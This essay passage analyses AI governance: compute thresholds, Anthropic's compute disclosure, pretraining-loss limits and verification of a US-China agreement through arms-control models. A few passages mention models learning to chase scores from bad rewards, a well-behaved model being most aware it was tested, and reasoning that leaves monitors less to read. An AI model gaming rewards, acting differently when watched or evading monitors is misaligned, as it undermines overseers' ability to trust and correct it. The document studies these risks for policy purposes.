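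| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Exporting the weights of a closed model requires a license | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | The developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The executive order did not explain why it set the trigger at 10^26 operations. The figure was a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, and it exceeded outside estimates of the training compute for every model released by then. The order used a trigger a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which at least allowed for the same compute being more dangerous in some fields than in others.

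The California law covers a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP. But the safety and incident reports concern only models above the threshold, so a company can be subject to the law while some of its best models are not. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.

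Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on statements by co-founder Sam McCandlish. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the figure to 10^25.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish and Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. Kaplan also predicted that a developer that didn't limit its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

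The count apparently includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed this on X. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been little help in determining which models the law covers. It is less clear how Anthropic counts compute that a model inherits from a predecessor, or compute that a larger model used to produce its training data.

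None of these runs was a missed violation, because no treaty limits AI training and training below the threshold does not break California's law. But they show how a treaty with a fixed trigger at 10^26 could miss violations. According to McCandlish, the compute threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

The statement is also narrower than some reactions to it suggest. It covers most of the company's released models, so it excludes internal models and may exclude the strongest public ones. And "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24.

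Anthropic has some interest in looking efficient. But McCandlish said that a 10^25 threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would not have volunteered this.

Anthropic needs a lot of compute even if its training runs are small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At MIRI's price of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 would cost $100 million, or about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A trigger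 applied to each run separately doesn't count the experiments that made the run efficient.

Lowering the state triggers to 10^25 would catch more of these models, though not for long. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, developers will make up for the tenfold cut in about 15 months, or 25 months if it grows threefold a year.

### How outsiders read the numbers

backslashN thought the news was really bad for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, called Plan A, would make all algorithmic progress public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier training takes less compute than people thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, and that the pause it envisaged could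 not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs on LessWrong, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. The word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, training another Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

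These are guesses, but the distinction is sound. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would take about four months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and they expect inspectors to find clusters of that size fairly easily. If 10^25 is enough, 1,000 chips could do it in the same time, and they are unsure whether inspectors would find a cluster that small. We can't tell from Anthropic's statement which case we are in. The safer case wouldn't last anyway, because at sixfold annual growth, another threefold reduction in the compute needed would take only about seven months.

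Even a careful outsider's estimate of training compute can be far off. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models started from a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on their operating costs. After the disclosure, he thought several of them had probably used less than 10^26, and he worked through what would follow if the true figure was a quarter of his guess.

One source of error was the number format. Developers can train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and the newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. An inspector who knows which chips a developer used and for how long, but assumes the wrong format, will therefore miscount the FLOP by a factor of two or more.

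If a treaty had banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, a rival government relying on an estimate like Nesov's could have falsely accused Anthropic of a violation. The same overestimate can also make an agency miss dangerous runs if the agency uses it to calculate a developer's efficiency. Tests show how capable a model is, so an agency that thinks training took four times as much compute as it did will conclude that the developer's methods are a quarter as efficient as they are. In the earlier example of setting triggers by quantile, underestimating every developer's multiplier fourfold would make the 95 percent trigger miss about 18 percent of dangerous runs instead of 5 percent.

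Inspectors with access to the chips would avoid most of this. But negotiators have to choose the first threshold before any inspectors arrive, and will base it on public estimates.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which would not require guessing how efficiently a developer pretrains its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for using this loss as a common measure of progress. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to pass a concrete milestone.

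To calculate the loss, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and look up the probability it assigned to each next token, a word or piece of a word. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

By this formula, GPT-4o, with a loss of 0.904 on a sample of OpenAI's code, gave the correct token an average probability of about 40 percent (geometric mean). An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, with a loss of 0.732, gave it about 48 percent.

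Pachocki argues that the measure summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and does not max out as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on loss could stop a model that a compute trigger had let through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considered the measure a better basis for pacing than compute, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

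Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own curve, and Kaplan did so four days later. Kaplan added scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and measures models once all their training is complete. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for individual models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
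|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses cannot be compared, because each company used its own test data and units. The scores are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup.

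### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit, first of all because it doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Suppose a treaty aimed to stop models that score above 145. A loss limit of 0.89 would falsely flag GPT-4.5 and miss o3. Any limit loose enough to let GPT-4.5 through would also let o3 through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to put a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling over them.

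Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reinforcement learning turned chatbots into reasoning models. An agency that had watched only the loss would have believed that the company was making no progress.

Loss and capability have both improved since that leap, but not at a fixed rate relative to each other. The score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the loss fell by 0.002 and then by 0.011. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a recent acceleration in loss at OpenAI, but capability scores did not accelerate equally.

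Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it makes a loss limit incomplete rather than harmful. But they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. A loss limit adopted now would then come too late to prevent the outcome that worries them most.

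The second objection is that developers can easily make their loss look worse. They can change how the learning rate falls near the end of training, train toward a slightly different goal, or use data formatted differently from the test data. The finished product may be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To look worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual method of dividing text into tokens was cheating or ordinary engineering.

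A compute count is harder to distort in this way, because developers gain from using less compute whether or not there is a rule, and an inspector can check the count against their chips.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan published results from an automated audit of four recent models, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored worst at 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

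This evidence is thin because it comes from four models made by one company, and the best behaved, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to realize it was being tested. There is also a risk on the other side, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the first two objections are much stronger.

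Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies may not train better models but keep discovering better methods, the unused methods pile up, and a thief or a company that abandons the limit could then advance very quickly. Kaplan's post and MIRI's research ban are both relevant to this problem. Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit, preferably with restrictions on pretraining research, because it would slow development and companies could amend it later.

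Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, including the experiments that a rule about single runs ignores. It is hard to decide which work counts. They say they prefer false positives, and would rather restrict some harmless research than exempt work that speeds up AI. Their definition is therefore a conservative bound and produces false alarms, as such bounds usually do, but these false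 alarms take away part of a company's compute budget without accusing it of anything.

### Could disclosure calibrate a compute trigger?

To calibrate a trigger, an agency needs the compute and the capability of the same model, just as the test-ban monitors needed the magnitude and the yield of the same explosion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published both for any one model. OpenAI released losses and dates, while Anthropic also released scores and an upper limit on the compute of models it did not name. Raschka asked for OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would be much closer to what an agency needs.

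Knowing only that a model's training compute was below some level gives a minimum for its developer's efficiency multiplier, but no maximum. Suppose a model is as capable as one that would take 10^27 FLOP to train by the reference method. If its developer reveals only that training used less than 10^26 FLOP, the multiplier is more than 10, but it could be 12 or 100. An agency can use this to reject estimates of 10 or less, but not to set a conservative bound, because that requires knowing how high the multiplier might be.

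The companies probably have the right data. Davidson guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish more of it. Suppose Anthropic disclosed that the model in this example took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its multiplier would be 20, and with a capability line at 10^26, the trigger for Anthropic would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If its methods then improved sixfold a year, after six months the multiplier would reach 49 and the trigger would fall to just over 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This calibration needs renewing at least every few months, and it should use internal models, because by November Anthropic's best internal model was already 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

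Someone would also have to check the figures. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement OpenAI made on its private code. Mowshowitz notes that the sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. For the other figures, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

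Such evaluators could learn a company's multiplier but might not be able to disclose it, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic suggest. If a treaty's capability line is public, they would also have to keep the company's trigger secret, because anyone could divide the line by the trigger to get the multiplier. They could then report only whether a run had exceeded the trigger, and a rival government would have to trust them a great deal.

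Voluntary disclosure would be most useful for correcting the estimate of the field's average. It would have shown that the public estimates of Anthropic's compute were wrong. It would help much less with the differences between developers, since DeepSeek's multiplier can't be reliably inferred from Anthropic's, and it wouldn't help at all with a secret project.

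## What repeated false alarms would do to a US-China agreement

Voluntary disclosure cannot expose a secret training run, so rival governments would need some right to look for one. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement that would give the United States and China that right. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and would let monitors follow the run. Each would get some warning of what the other was building without having to give up any capability.

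National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, assumes that both governments want such an agreement. That is plausible only if neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, because a country that expected this would not want to warn its rival.

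Daley expects the monitoring itself to cause trouble. Records that show whether a country has kept its word may also show how often its laboratories run experiments, how reliable its computers are and which data centers do military work. A government that fears this will hand over fewer records, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Officials who dislike the agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so make the first government more afraid of spying. Better software doesn't end this cycle, because it can find more secrets as well as more violations in the same records.

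This is a theory built on studies of nuclear and biological arms control. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether each side is complying, but he concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

Daley's rule concerns only compute. The choice between a central estimate and a conservative bound matters more if the parties also require each other to declare any run that will cross a capability threshold. The secretariat would then need a compute trigger to decide which undeclared runs to question, and it would request access to every run it flagged.

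### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of the runs under suspicion are violations. A conservative trigger catches 95 percent of the violations and flags 30 percent of the harmless runs. A central one catches 45 percent and flags 3 percent. These error rates are close to those in the earlier worked example for efficiency, and the 2 percent is invented. Out of 1,000 suspected runs, the two triggers would give these results:

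| | Conservative trigger | Central trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 19 | 9 |
| Violations missed | 1 | 11 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 294 | 29 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 6% | 23% |
| Chance that an unflagged run is a violation | 0.15% | 1.1% |

A run that the conservative trigger doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless. But the trigger flags nearly a third of the runs it checks, and about 15 of every 16 alarms are false.

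A rival may still act on an alarm that is probably false. Under the Livermore model's decision rule, a 6 percent chance of a violation justifies action if missing a violation would be more than about 15 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a secret lead in AI could become permanent will think the ratio is higher.

Distrust has a similar effect. An official who puts the chance of cheating at 20 percent instead of 2 percent beforehand will raise it to 44 percent after the same conservative alarm. O'Neill does not call this prejudice, since the initial belief may come from real experience with the other side.

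A government could also act on an alarm without accusing anyone, by quietly speeding up its own AI program. Its rival would see the acceleration without knowing the reason, and might take it as evidence of bad faith.

Repeated alarms can easily seem like stronger evidence than they are, because their errors may share a cause. Three conservative alarms about one country would raise the probability of a violation from 2 percent to 39 percent if their errors were independent. If all three came from the same overestimate of one company's efficiency, the first would raise the probability to 6 percent and the other two would add nothing.

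A correct charge can also appear among weak ones. In 1987 the White House listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of various treaties. O'Neill compared the list with a reply from the Arms Control Association, a group that favored such treaties, and found that six of the disputes depended on uncertain facts. The White House and the association agreed that a radar station at Krasnoyarsk was a violation, but the list also included nuclear tests that were probably legal.

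### Cooperation that stops and restarts

An agreement would produce alarms year after year, so how the parties respond to each one matters a great deal. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a similar problem in a cartel whose members promise to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price may fall because a firm cheated or because customers bought less. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete freely for a fixed period and then resume cooperating.

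In the model, no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it, yet price wars keep breaking out. The firms fight them because each would overproduce if low prices had no consequences.

For a treaty, let a be the chance that two compliant parties have a false alarm in a given round, and let L be the number of rounds for which an alarm suspends cooperation. Cooperation lasts 1/a rounds on average before a suspension of L rounds, so

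share of rounds spent cooperating = (1/a) / (1/a + L) = 1 / (1 + aL)

Green and Porter derive an equivalent formula. In their example, a low price sets off a price war in 2.5 percent of the weeks when the cartel is cooperating, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the firms cooperate 80 percent of the time.

| Chance of a false alarm per round | Suspension of 1 round | 4 rounds | 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
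| 3% | 97% | 89% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% | 63% |
| 30% | 77% | 45% | 22% |

With four-round suspensions, two governments that never cheat would cooperate 83 percent of the time if false alarms came in 5 percent of rounds, and 45 percent of the time if they came in 30 percent. Cooperation could be much less frequent, because a round may contain many suspected runs. If every round had ten harmless suspected runs and errors were independent, the central trigger would produce at least one false alarm in 26 percent of rounds, and the conservative trigger in 97 percent. The governments would then cooperate 49 percent of the time under the central trigger and 20 percent under the conservative one.

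Ignoring the alarms would let two honest governments cooperate all the time, but it would also let either government cheat without consequences.

The same model shows how much temptation a trigger can withstand. Let v be the value of a cooperative round compared with a suspended one, and let d be the chance that a violation sets off an alarm. If governments value future rounds as much as the present one, a violation doesn't pay as long as the gain from it is less than

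v × L × (d − a) / (1 + aL)

Cheating raises the chance of a suspension from a to d. If a suspension follows, the cheater loses L rounds of the agreement's average value, which false alarms have already reduced to v/(1 + aL) per round.

With one suspected run per round and four-round suspensions, the conservative trigger deters violations worth up to 1.2v, and the central trigger deters those worth up to 1.5v. The conservative trigger catches more than twice as many violations but deters less, because its false alarms leave the parties with less cooperation to lose. If suspensions last only one or two rounds, the conservative trigger deters slightly more than the central trigger.

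The calculation favors the central trigger because it leaves out developers that know they are efficient enough to stay below it. Neither trigger can deter a government that expects a single violation to give it a permanent lead, because that government would no longer need the agreement.

The evidence for the model comes from business. Green and Porter thought it fit the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, and Porter's estimates for that cartel were close to the ten-week example. Arms control has fit the model less well. Despite years of "likely violation" findings, neither government suspended the 150-kiloton limit, though the findings did cause mistrust and delay ratification. Perhaps the limit survived because neither side had much to gain from slightly larger tests. The gains from a secret AI project might be far greater.

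The firms in Green and Porter's model also know one another's costs, and after each price war they resume cooperating as if it had never happened. Governments remember accusations, so a second suspension might last longer than the first.

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) models agreements that no third party enforces. One of its paradoxical results is that governments will use verification technology less often when it is better.

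This can happen in a simple game where a country gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. If an inspection finds half of all violations, inspectors must check half the time to remove the incentive to cheat. If it finds 90 percent, checking 28 percent of the time is enough. Fewer inspections would expose fewer secrets, so accurate inspections could slow Daley's loop, as long as critics did not mistake infrequent inspections for neglect.

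### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious events. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, in 1960 the Americans had suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviets had proposed three. In February 1963 the Americans lowered their number to seven.

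The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov denied that the number had any scientific basis and insisted on no more than two or three, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Officials in Washington also disagreed among themselves about the number. In April the United States and Britain reportedly offered to spread a fixed total over seven years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* put that total at 30, or slightly more than four a year.

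Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections in July, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The treaty signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground, so it needed no inspectors.

Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. But the difference between three and seven visits mattered. If ten of 70 suspicious events in a year were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68 percent chance. A government would still have to decide whether 37 percent was enough.

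Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argued that judging another country's cooperation is a political problem in its own right. In the test-ban talks, governments agreed on verification when the most important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not be too burdensome. Players who did not want a treaty made the checks harder to agree on. This evidence is historical and comes from one long set of negotiations between the same rivals.

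Following Gallagher, Daley treats "adequate" verification as a political settlement. Scientists can measure detection limits and false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Both sides in the test-ban debate relied on real uncertainties. Opponents stressed the conditions under which a country could most easily muffle an explosion in a large cavity, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and keep the test secret.

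The efficiency multiplier would make such arguments easy. An opponent could always name a higher quantile than the one negotiators chose and describe a developer efficient enough to escape, while a supporter could quote the median and call that developer unlikely. New evidence might not settle the matter. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warned that states tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes, as several governments did with Iraq's missing growth medium.

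### Responses short of suspension

Suspending cooperation after every alarm is a crude policy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists milder responses to ambiguous evidence. The monitoring side could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or company, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the other side switch off some of its computers during the investigation. The parties could also impose a partial penalty to discourage a country from committing many small, ambiguous breaches.

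The repeated-cooperation formula shows how much a second check could help. The table again assumes that there is one suspected run per round and that suspensions last four rounds, but the parties suspend cooperation only if the check fails to clear the run. An accurate check confirms 90 percent of the violations it examines and clears 95 percent of the harmless runs. A weak check confirms 70 percent of violations and clears 60 percent of harmless runs.

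| Arrangement | Harmless runs that lead to suspension | Violations that lead to suspension | Rounds spent cooperating | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central trigger alone | 3% | 45% | 89% | 1.5v |
| Central trigger, accurate check | 0.15% | 41% | 99% | 1.6v |
| Conservative trigger alone | 30% | 95% | 45% | 1.2v |
| Conservative trigger, weak check | 12% | 67% | 68% | 1.5v |
| Conservative trigger, accurate check | 1.5% | 86% | 94% | 3.2v |

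A conservative trigger followed by an accurate check deters about twice as much as any other arrangement, with only a small loss of cooperation. A conservative trigger followed by a weak check deters no more than the central trigger alone and interrupts cooperation more often.

The conservative trigger also produces eight times as many requests for access as the central one, and Daley's loop suggests that governments might respond by restricting what inspectors can see. The accurate check would then turn into the weak one, so a low trigger could undermine the inspections that justify it. Parties that can't agree on thorough access should therefore prefer a trigger closer to the central estimate, even though it would miss more violations.

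Using several independent sources of evidence would make a check more accurate. Baker and colleagues describe six that they consider largely independent: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowers and interviews are closer to being usable, because much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

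The chip records and power meters mostly show how much computing a country did and what kind. If both confirm the same training compute, they rule out a counting error but don't measure the efficiency multiplier. To settle a false alarm about efficiency, inspectors would have to test the model or hear from people who had worked on it.

Governments have sometimes handled suspected violations in private. After the 1963 treaty, American officials identified Soviet "technical violations", but a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both countries public criticism, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The treaty survived, though we can't tell how much keeping the matter private helped. Private consultation at least lets a government withdraw a mistaken charge without embarrassment, which the Reagan administration found hard to do with charges it had made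 publicly.

Consultation on AI would have to be fast. Daley warns that finding a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The secretariat would need reports during training and a quick way to challenge them.

Mild first responses to an alarm must also be backed by a serious final one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that American negotiators in the 1970s had relied on the possibility of detection alone to deter violations. The model supports this complaint, since an alarm that never leads to a loss deters nobody. Daley suggests stricter inspections and suspending the parties' access to each other's markets.

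The parties could also agree on error rates in advance, as the IAEA's advisers did for plutonium, so that both know how many false alarms to expect. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate and 40 harmless runs under suspicion in a year, they should expect about one. If the errors were independent, the chance of five or more would be less than 1 percent. That many alarms would be a reason to investigate, though a shared error about efficiency could also explain them.

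An agreed rate would help only if governments kept to their promised responses. The dispute over three or seven inspections led several mathematicians to study how best to use a fixed quota of visits. Michael Maschler showed that an inspector gains by openly committing to a strategy before seeing the evidence. O'Neill doubts that governments could keep such a commitment when the evidence is weak and the treaty is valuable. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by having the secretariat automatically request clarification after every flag, so that no government had to decide whether to start a dispute.

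Someone would first have to measure the error rates in a way both sides accepted. Daley proposes joint tests with agreed assumptions about how a country might cheat, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban. An AI panel would have to work in much shorter cycles.
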